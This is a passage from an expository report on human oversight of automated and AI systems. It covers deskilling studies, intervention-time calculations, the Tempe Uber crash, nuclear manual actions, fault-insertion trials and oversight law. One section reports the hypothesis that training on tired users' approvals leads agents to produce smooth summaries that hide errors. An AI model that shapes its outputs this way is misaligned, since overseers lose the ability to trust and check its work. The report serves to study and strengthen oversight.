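But this was an observational study of past records, with no similar clinics without AI for comparison, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One possible cause is workload, since the clinics' total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in the later period, and hurried or tired doctors may find less. Patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex missed. Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. Since such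 software usually raises detection, this suggests the work or the patients had changed, though it could also mean that doctors searched less carefully in all their examinations.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. If so, their detection rate might recover after a few weeks without the software, but we can't tell from the study whether it did.

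Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. This would suggest that a programmer forgets how the program fits together sooner than how to write a loop.

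#### Skills that never form

Someone who starts using AI before learning a task has a different problem, which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied in an Anthropic experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant that could write correct code for the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

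The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when they oversee a coding agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Scores seem to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who checked that they understood the code it gave them, typically scored 65% or more, while those who handed it the work typically scored below 40%. But the programmers chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

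Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but its scope is narrower. Shen and Tamkin measured what people had learned immediately after a session of about an hour, not whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The assistant was also a chat window beside the code. People might learn even less from an agent that does the whole task, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test one.

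### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to software agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over the work that keeps its user's judgement and knowledge in practice, and the routine approvals left to her encourage quick decisions. When something unusual happens, she has to switch to slow, careful thinking, which is hard to do in the middle of a task.

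They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make errors harder to notice, so users approve even more. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because approval no longer reliably shows that an action was correct and that somebody checked it.

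The steps are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The claim is about people who oversee an agent over time, but most of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do a task. They describe the training loop as a possibility, and confirming it would require data on how users' attention and an agent's style change together. Some overseers may even improve their skills. A programmer who reads an agent's code carefully every day could learn techniques from it, much as the more inquisitive participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned from their assistant.

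Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent's user must authorise actions as they arise rather than just judge search results, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. But rapid improvement doesn't prove that people will fail to adapt, since a better agent might also need less correction. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but argue that no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge.

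### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies but don't test them. One is deliberate friction, meaning steps that make the user think before she approves. She might have to write down her own view before she sees the agent's, or say, for example, what evidence would change her mind. Employers can also add breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.

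Friction has the most direct support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These participants accepted wrong answers less often than people who got the answer together with an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and mainly people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited. The experiment was also short, and programmers who at first stop to think about a question may later answer it out of habit.

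Rotation is meant to prevent the decline in attention after half an hour that Bainbridge described. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps avoided this decline if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This supports giving breaks to people who watch a nearly empty display. Reviewing code is more varied, and a reviewer who rotates to a new project has to recover its context first, which could outweigh the benefit of the rest.

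Evidence that practice helps comes mainly from aviation. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared groups of pilots and did not test a training programme. It found more loss of hand-flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. Neither study shows how many hours of practice would be enough.

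Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This could also help reviewers catch real errors, because it makes errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. However, reviewers have to spend time finding the planted errors, and an employer could use the results to rank its staff. Mitchell and colleagues raise this danger of surveillance for all methods that monitor the reviewer.

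Most of these remedies need an organisation to arrange and pay for them. A programmer who works alone has nobody to rotate with, and a driver won't plant errors in her own car. Practice is the easiest remedy for them to adopt. The driver can switch the assistant off on a quiet road, and the programmer can write some of her code herself, though she then loses some of the time the agent was meant to save.

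## Calculating whether an intervention can arrive in time

Practice can make a user faster, but she may still be too slow if the system leaves her too little time. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Before anyone has to rely on such a button, a designer can compare the time a user needs to intervene with the time available.

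### What each time consists of

The time available runs from the first sign the user could notice to the commit point. It is often much shorter than the time for which the danger exists. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, a trade-press article, separates the two by measuring time from the event and then counting the delay until the operators receive a cue. If dirt covers a parking assistant's camera ten seconds before the car reaches a wall, but the display gives no sign of the problem for the first eight, the driver has two seconds to notice and respond.

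An intervention takes as long as the user's response plus the machine's delay in carrying it out. The delay is easy to forget because the user has already acted. A car keeps rolling after the driver presses the brake. A warehouse system that sends changes to suppliers once an hour can hold a correction for 59 minutes, and a coding agent may complete its current command before it receives a stop instruction.

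The time a user has to respond is the time available minus the time the machine needs. If an alarm sounds 7 seconds before the commit point and the car needs the last 2 seconds, the driver has 5 seconds to respond.

### The share of users who respond in time

If drivers need 3 seconds on average and have 3 seconds, many of them will still hit the obstacle. The designer therefore needs to know the share of users who need less time than they have.

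Analysts of nuclear accidents estimate this share with a method called HCR/ORE, short for "human cognitive reliability/operator reliability experiment". It assumes that response times follow a right-skewed, lognormal curve. The chance of responding in time is then:

P(in time) = Φ(ln(T/m)/s)

T is the time left for the response, m is the median response time, and s measures how widely response times vary between people. Φ uses the standard bell curve to convert the result into the share of people who respond in time. When T equals m, the logarithm is zero and that share is 50%.

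If the median takeover time is 3 seconds, close to the averages in studies of drivers, and the standard deviation is 0.5 on a natural log scale, about two thirds of drivers need between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds.

- With 3 seconds, ln(3/3)/0.5 = 0, and 50% respond in time.
- With 5 seconds, ln(5/3)/0.5 = 1.02, and 85% do.
- With 7 seconds, ln(7/3)/0.5 = 1.69, and 95% do.

Allowing two extra seconds gives 35 more drivers in a hundred enough time to respond, but another two seconds adds only 10. The designer would need to allow 9.6 seconds, more than three times the median response time, to include 99 in a hundred. The mean response time in this example is 3.4 seconds, and if the designer allowed only that long, 40 drivers in a hundred would respond too late.

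The share of drivers who are late depends on the spread as well as the median. If s were 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the median stayed the same, 14% of drivers given 7 seconds would be late instead of 5%.

A quick response is no use if it is the wrong one, and some people never respond at all. The chance that an intervention succeeds is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(chooses rightly) × P(in time)

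If 95% of drivers notice the alarm, 90% of those choose a suitable manoeuvre, and 85% of those act within the 5 seconds available, about 73% of drivers intervene successfully (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85). Even with unlimited time, the figure would not rise above 86%. To exceed that limit, a designer has to make the alarm harder to miss or the right choice more obvious. Gaube and colleagues list similar factors without calculating a probability. They say error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work.

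Each factor has to apply only to the people left after the previous one. Takeover averages exclude drivers who never responded, so P(notices) has to account for them.

### Time margins in nuclear plants

Some American nuclear plants rely on staff to walk to a valve or switch during a fire and operate it by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on whether they can do this in time. It compares the time available, from the cue to the harmful consequence, with the time needed for diagnosis and implementation. Implementation includes fetching tools, walking to the place, doing the work and checking that it worked.

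The NRC considers an action feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available, even if only one attempt in three succeeds. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A plant shows that an action is feasible by having a randomly chosen crew perform it without special preparation while being timed. If a fire could disable the equipment at any moment, the analyst has to assume it does so at the moment that leaves the crew the least time.

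An exercise can't reproduce everything that slows people down in a real fire. The NRC's list includes locked doors, stiff valve wheels, smoke, noise, fire hoses in the way, protective masks, and differences in strength, memory and reaction to stress. A plant must therefore show that it has time to spare. In 2004 a panel of experts suggested that a factor of two would reasonably cover these uncertainties, so an action that took 18 minutes in the exercise would need at least 36 minutes available. The NRC printed this result to illustrate the reasoning and warned against treating it as a general rule.

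The lognormal formula shows why a fixed factor can't suit every task. If the exercise took exactly the median time, doubling that time would cover 99% of crews when s is 0.3, 92% when s is 0.5, and only 81% when s is 0.8. If the crew in the exercise was faster than most, doubling its time would cover fewer.

#### Objections to the curve

The formula produces precise percentages from inputs that may be guesses. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) calculated the reliability of manual actions during fires for a Korean reference plant, using timing information from interviews with operators. People may misjudge how long they would take in an emergency they have never experienced. Measured times can also be unrealistic if the test leaves out what makes the real event confusing, as Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX did.

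The ends of the curve are especially uncertain. Forty measured responses can locate the middle fairly well, but they give almost no information about the slowest person in a thousand. The estimate for that person comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and two shapes that fit the forty measurements equally well can give estimates that differ by a large factor.

A deeper objection is that people often fail for reasons other than lack of time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, cooling water escaped through a stuck valve for more than two hours before anyone closed the valve behind it. The operators had misunderstood what was happening, and they spent most of that period acting on the wrong idea. A separate factor for choosing the right action solves part of this problem, as long as the analyst doesn't assume that this factor improves automatically as T grows.

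The formula also treats the time available as known and unrelated to how quickly the person responds, but the same event can affect both. Heavy rain lengthens a car's stopping distance, which shortens T, and makes the road harder to see, which raises m. An analyst who combines T from bad conditions with m from good conditions will get an overly optimistic answer.

These objections make the formula a poor way to prove that a system is safe to three decimal places, but it is much better for identifying designs that can't work. If the time left for the response is shorter than half the median, no reasonable value of s will make the design work.

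### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and intervene if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from vehicle data, videos and simulations.

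| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian; the software takes her for a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian comes within an attentive driver's normal view |
| 2.5 | Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning would have sounded, had Uber not switched it off |
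| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes would have started |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an emergency and holds back any braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Most of the available time passed between the software detecting the pedestrian and recognising the danger. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's lane. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

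Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software gave no alert during the pause, and Uber expected the operator to see the danger herself.

#### What was left to the operator

Braking as hard as it could from 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond.

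That is a cautious estimate, because it subtracts roughly the whole stopping time. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. At the braking force the police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds at full speed. It was 243 feet away when it left the curve, so by this calculation the operator had about 2.7 seconds to react. If attentive operators have a median response time of 1.5 seconds and a spread of 0.5, 88% of them would have braked in time.

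The operator in Tempe wasn't paying attention, so a fairer test of the design is how many distracted operators would have braked in time if an alarm had sounded. The table uses the earlier median response time of 3 seconds and spread of 0.5, and counts back from the last moment to brake, 1.1 seconds before impact.

| When the alarm sounds | Seconds before impact | Time left for the response | Share who brake in time |
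|---|---|---|---|
| As Uber built it | 0.2 | None | 0% |
| On recognising the emergency, without the pause | 1.2 | 0.1 seconds | 0% |
| Volvo's own warning | 2.5 | 1.4 seconds | 6% |
| When Uber's later software recognised the pedestrian, in a simulation | 4.5 | 3.4 seconds | 60% |
| At the first radar detection | 5.6 | 4.5 seconds | 79% |

Removing the pause would hardly have helped the operator, because the software recognised the emergency too late for any person to act on an alarm. The pause did use up the last time available for braking. The bottom row isn't a realistic design, although it looks best, because a car that sounded an alarm for every object its radar detected near the road would sound it constantly.

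The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The timeline supports both findings, because the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but once she had looked away, nothing in the car could have drawn her attention back in time to prevent it.

#### Mountain View, five days later

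On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using its Autopilot driver assistance hit a barrier between two branches of a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car began to steer left 7 seconds before the crash, while following another vehicle. By 4 seconds before the crash, it was no longer following anything. In the last 3 seconds it accelerated from 62 to 70.8 mph, and the driver neither braked nor steered away.

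The car gave no collision warning, so the time available depends on which sign one counts from. A driver watching closely might have questioned the drift with 7 seconds left, though small steering movements are normal when following another car. The acceleration towards the barrier was unmistakable, but it left less than 3 seconds. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last 6 seconds, and the NTSB later concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him.

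The NRC's guidance describes this problem in power plants. Operators are likely to miss a valve closing by itself if the only sign is that one small light replaces another. The NRC therefore recommends assigning someone to watch the equipment or writing frequent checks into the procedure. Neither works well for a driver whose car handles the motorway correctly for months.

### Holding an order for the stock manager

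The same calculation applies to a warehouse, with hours in place of seconds. Suppose an order for 400 tins of paint appears in the stock manager's list, and she typically takes six working hours to reach it, make a telephone call and change it. Her response time varies far more than a driver's, so this example uses a spread of 1. If the system sends the order after two working hours, she has a 14% chance of changing it in time. The chance rises to 61% if the system waits eight working hours, and to 92% if it waits 24.

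Holding the order gives the manager more time to intervene, even if the forecast is no better and the manager is no faster. But goods that arrive three days later require three more days of stock. At 30 tins a day, that is 90 more tins, which cost $4.50 a day to store at 5 cents each per day.

But the manager also has to notice that this order is wrong. If she has several hundred lines to read, she might notice it 30% of the time and then choose the right correction 90% of the time. With the longest hold, her chance of success is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 25%. If the list marked orders that differ greatly from the usual quantity, and she noticed 80% of the wrong ones, her chance with an eight-hour hold would be 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.61, or about 44%. Marking unusual orders would therefore help more than extending the hold by two days. With both the marks and the longest hold, she would succeed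 about 66% of the time.

The smooth curve fits office work less well than it fits reactions to an alarm. An order that appears on Friday evening with a 24-hour hold goes out before anyone returns on Monday. No practical hold is long enough to reach a manager on a two-week holiday. The system should count only hours when someone is on duty towards the hold, and each order needs a second person who can change it. Gaube and colleagues list the time available for oversight among organisational factors, along with clear responsibilities. This example supports that view, because the employer decides how many lines the manager must read and who replaces her.

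### Delaying an agent's messages

An agent that answers customers' emails can pass its commit point in a fraction of a second. Once a customer has read that she will get a refund, no one can cancel the message. The software around the agent can delay the commit point by holding each message in an outbox before sending it.

Suppose the user gets a notification on her phone and needs a median of 20 seconds to see it, read the message and cancel, with a spread of 0.8. With a 5-second delay, 4% of users would cancel in time, compared with 69% for 30 seconds and 99% for two minutes. Email programs already offer a short delay for messages that people write and send without an agent. Gmail's can last up to 30 seconds, which is often enough for someone who has just pressed Send and is still looking at the screen. An agent's user may be in a meeting, and if she sees only half of the notifications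 within two minutes, the chance of stopping a bad message is about 50%, however quickly she can cancel after seeing one. Extending the delay to an hour would help mainly because she would be more likely to look at her phone in that time.

The delay matters more when the agent sends messages in quick succession. If it sends one every 10 seconds and the user needs a minute to stop it, six go out after the first sign of trouble. If an outbox holds each message for two minutes, none of the six go out, as long as one command cancels everything waiting. That command should act on the outbox, because a "stop" message to the agent may take effect too late.

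Some messages can't be delayed for long. A customer in a live chat will leave within two minutes, and a held reply can become wrong if the customer writes again in the meantime. The software could set the delay according to how much harm a mistake would do, such as a few seconds for a note to a colleague and an hour for a message to every customer. Before releasing a message, it should also check that nobody has added to the conversation.

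### Where to find the missing time

When a calculation shows that users will often be too late, the designer has several ways to change it.

| Design choice | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn earlier | The time available starts sooner | More false alarms, which users learn to ignore |
| Delay the commit point | The time available ends later | Useful actions wait too |
| Make the action reversible | The user can correct it after it has run | Some effects remain |
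| Reach a safe state automatically | The outcome no longer depends on the user's speed | The system must recognise the danger itself |

An earlier warning can even make the result worse. In the earlier example, 85% of drivers with 5 seconds to respond are fast enough. Sounding the alarm one second sooner raises this to 92%, but the car then has to predict further ahead, which can cause more false alarms. If these reduce the share of drivers who take notice from 95% to 85%, the product of the two shares falls from 0.81 to 0.78. The designer needs to measure both effects before changing the alarm's timing.

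A delay works well for actions that are valuable but not urgent, including most orders, many emails and nearly all deletions. Full reversibility is better, because the user can respond to the result instead of having to spot the mistake beforehand. But some actions are only partly reversible. For example, a second email can correct a promise, but the customer will still remember the first one. Such actions still need a delay for the part that can't be undone.

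Neither is available to a car travelling at 44 mph, because its movement can't be put on hold. If a warning can't come early enough, the car has to act without the driver. According to NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The factory-fitted automatic brakes avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, without any response from the driver. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track, where a car of the same model either missed a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

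Which state is safe depends on the situation. A messaging agent can leave its drafts unsent. If a warehouse component stops ordering, the shelves empty, so it would be safer to keep ordering the usual 150 tins. A car that stops in a fast lane may avoid one crash but cause another. The automatic response also has to detect danger that the main system misses, which is a reason to give it separate software and, where possible, separate sensors.

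The choice between people and automatic protection has been contentious in nuclear plants. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, opposed a proposed rule that would have let plants substitute manual actions for physical fire protection, and noted that most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft had also opposed it. The NRC dropped the rule because it wouldn't have reduced exemption requests as intended, but continued to consider manual actions case by case. Under the guidance, a plant that can't show that its staff will succeed in time should use other protection, such as fire barriers with automatic detection and suppression. Uber also relied more on automatic protection when it resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018. It kept Volvo's warning and automatic brakes on while its own software drove, and removed the one-second pause.

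## Testing user control, and what laws and standards require

A designer can put a fault into a working system and measure how often users notice it, and how quickly and how well they respond. Car makers have long used such trials to judge whether drivers can cope with a failure, but most laws on human oversight don't require them.

### A trial with inserted faults

Suppose testers want to know whether stock managers can stop bad orders. They start by choosing faults from past incidents and an analysis of what could go wrong, such as a forecast inflated by one contractor's purchase or a duplicate order after a network failure. For each fault, they write down the first sign a manager could notice, the commit point and the responses that count as correct. If the component orders the same paint twice, the correct response is to cancel only one of the orders.

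Testers should simulate the cause of a fault and everything it does to the display. Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX didn't do this, so the pilots faced an easier problem than the real one. Testers should also include some orders that are unusual but correct, such as a large one before a public holiday. Otherwise, a manager who cancels every unusual order would get a perfect score.

The managers then do their normal work in a copy of the warehouse system that sends nothing to suppliers. The workload has to be realistic, because a trial with ten orders an hour would reveal little about a manager who has to read several hundred. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

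Before the first fault, the system must work properly long enough for people to come to rely on it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do other flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. For a warehouse, building up that reliance probably takes days of ordinary orders.

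The testers insert the fault at a random moment, without warning. Participants agree beforehand that the testers won't tell them everything, and learn the details afterwards. A manager's response to the first fault is the most informative, because she will then look for others. The testers can insert more faults later, but they should report those results separately.

| What testers record | Warehouse | Coding agent |
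|---|---|---|
| Detection | Questions the faulty order | Questions the dangerous command |
| Time | From the order's appearance until the change takes effect | From the first visible sign until the agent halts |
| Correctness | Cuts the order to a sensible quantity | Stops the deletion and keeps the useful edits |
| Recovery | Ordering resumes and no shelf runs empty | The tests pass and the programmer knows what changed |
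| False alarms | Cancels correct orders | Stops harmless commands |

A manager may also notice a fault and decide to do nothing, so testers should ask her afterwards what she saw. Anthropic's test of permission prompts recorded only approvals and refusals, so its results don't show whether people missed the danger or saw it and didn't care.

#### Comparison groups

If 65 of 100 faulty orders do no harm, the managers may not deserve the credit. A supplier might have rung to query a strange quantity, or the extra paint might have sold. To find out, the testers randomly assign some managers to a group that sees the same orders but has no way to change them. Another group has the ordinary controls and is told which order is faulty as soon as it appears. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

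| Group | Faulty orders that do harm, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No way to intervene | 60 |
| Ordinary controls, no warning | 35 |
| Ordinary controls, told which order is faulty | 10 |

The managers who worked without a warning prevented harm in about 25 cases (95% confidence interval about 12 to 38, with 100 people in each group), not 65. The controls gave them the chance to prevent harm in about 50 cases, and they missed half of these chances, mostly because they didn't notice the fault or didn't recognise it as one. A clearer display might help in some of the missed cases, but not in the 10 where managers knew which order was faulty and still failed, perhaps because they had too little time or didn't know the right quantity.

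False alarms can cancel out the benefit of intervening. Suppose one order in a thousand is faulty, and managers prevent the harm from a quarter of faulty orders but also cancel 2% of correct ones. For every 1,000 orders, they prevent an average of 0.25 harmful orders and stop about 20 correct ones. If a harmful order costs $1,000, intervening is worthwhile only if stopping a correct order costs less than about $12.50.

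Testers can't have people drive on a public road in a car whose pedals don't work. They can do this in a simulator, but simulators have drawbacks for measuring takeover times.

### How many people have to succeed

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a rating, called controllability, for how well people can cope with a malfunction. The rating has four classes. The last column of the table is a calculation, not a requirement of the standard.

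| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Error-free trials needed to support this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | No percentage to test |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | 29 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None |

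Engineers combine this class with ratings for how severe the harm could be and how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters. The result determines how strict the development process must be, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a malfunction that could kill someone in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Arguing that drivers will cope can therefore reduce a manufacturer's work, so there is good reason to demand evidence for that claim.

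The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), which the European research project RESPONSE 3 wrote for advanced driver assistance systems, describes how to get that evidence. Testers decide what counts as passing, then expose twenty ordinary drivers to the fault without telling them it is coming. If all twenty pass, the manufacturer may claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers can control the situation.

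To see why, suppose that only 85% can. The chance that twenty randomly chosen drivers all pass is then 0.85 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

If the true share were lower, the chance would be lower still. A perfect result would therefore be surprising, with a probability below 5%, unless more than 85% of drivers can cope. For any claimed share p, the number of error-free trials n has to satisfy:

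pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

To support a claim of 99%, the manufacturer needs 299 trials with no failures. If one driver fails, it needs 473 trials in total.

ISO 26262 accepts the twenty-driver test as evidence for class C2, although C2 means that 90% of drivers can cope and the test supports only 85%. If exactly 90% could cope, all twenty would pass 12% of the time. For C1, according to the standard, a test may not be feasible because it would need so many people. That is an obstacle on a test track, where each driver needs a car, a safety crew and an hour or two, but much less of one for software, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers show.

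A good design can also fail a small test. If 95% of drivers can control a malfunction, there is only a 36% chance that all twenty will pass. A manufacturer whose design fails will be tempted to try again with twenty new people, but each repetition makes a lucky pass more likely. If only 85% of drivers can control the malfunction, there is an 18% chance that all twenty will pass in at least one of five attempts. Manufacturers should therefore announce each test in advance and report all of them.

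The calculation accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for bias if the twenty drivers are all young employees of the manufacturer, or if they suspect something is about to happen.

ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions. If a camera works perfectly but the software mistakes an advertisement for a speed limit sign, nothing has malfunctioned, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, applies. Many errors made by learned components are of this kind.

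### Finding out why an intervention failed

A trial shows how often people fail, but designers also need to know what to change. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for this from a week-long research seminar in 2025. Its task layer consists of the job, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation. In its oversight layer, people watch the task layer and step in. One person can have a role in both layers. The stock manager is in the task layer when she orders paint and in the oversight layer when she checks what the component has ordered.

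Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by who does it and what they look at:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. The stock manager cuts an order from 400 tins to 150.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over days or weeks. A developer sees that the component keeps overreacting to one-off purchases and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. An officer finds that too many orders break an agreement with a supplier and demands a change.

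People who can't solve a problem in their own role can pass it on. The manager can correct the paint order but not the forecasting method, so she reports the pattern to the developer. A trial with inserted faults can also check whether the report reaches someone who can act on it.

Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also depends on the overseer's capability and on whether intervening is feasible, two factors that build on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Capability covers her authority, skill, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with others. Feasibility depends on whether a suitable action exists at that moment and whether its effort, cost and risk are acceptable.

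A night clerk who sees that an order for 400 tins is wrong but has no permission to change it lacks capability. If the manager has permission but the lorry has already left, the intervention isn't feasible. The employer can fix the first problem by giving the clerk access, but training can't make it possible to change the order after the lorry has left.

The boundary is not always clear. A manager may leave a doubtful order unchanged because her employer would blame her for an empty shelf. This could be described as unwillingness to intervene or as a case where intervening has too many consequences for her. In practice, examining both matters more than choosing a label, because a company that looks only at the manager will probably send her for training and not change how it assigns blame.

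Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a danger that each of two official overseers would leave the job to the other. The template can therefore reveal problems on paper, but it would take trials before and after its adoption to show whether organisations that use it catch more errors. The researchers also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might instead need limits set before deployment.

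### What the rules demand

Four texts show how differently rule-makers approach user control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text of July 2026. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's help. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. California's privacy regulations define how much a person must be involved in an automated decision for it to count as human.

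| Rule | Time for the user to act | Success rate | What must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | None | None | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds in most cases | None for drivers | A takeover request, a check on the driver and an automatic stop |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | None | None | A process for transferring control, and ways to verify it |
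| California's definition | None | None | A reviewer with knowledge, relevant information and authority |

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm each identification, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

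The word "effectively" could support a demand for evidence, but the article doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch or how much time they must have. A provider might comply by including a stop button that most people would press too late. Technical standards could set these minimums. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the standards for high-risk systems are due by the end of 2026, but notes that the one on accuracy describes how to measure it without setting a minimum.

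The article has not taken effect yet. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even then, the duties will not apply to most of the systems discussed so far, because ordering paint and editing code are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the EU regulates AI in cars mainly through its vehicle-approval rules.

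Where the article does apply, it places most of the burden on the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a provider must build oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also say responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, while the deployer decides how many cases each overseer must review in an hour.

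Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button suits software agents. An automatic stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and restoring an earlier state works only if a safe earlier state exists.

#### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 is the only one of the four that sets times. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has covered speeds up to 130 km/h. The car may drive itself only on roads where physical barriers separate the two directions of traffic and pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it normally may not start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the demand began.

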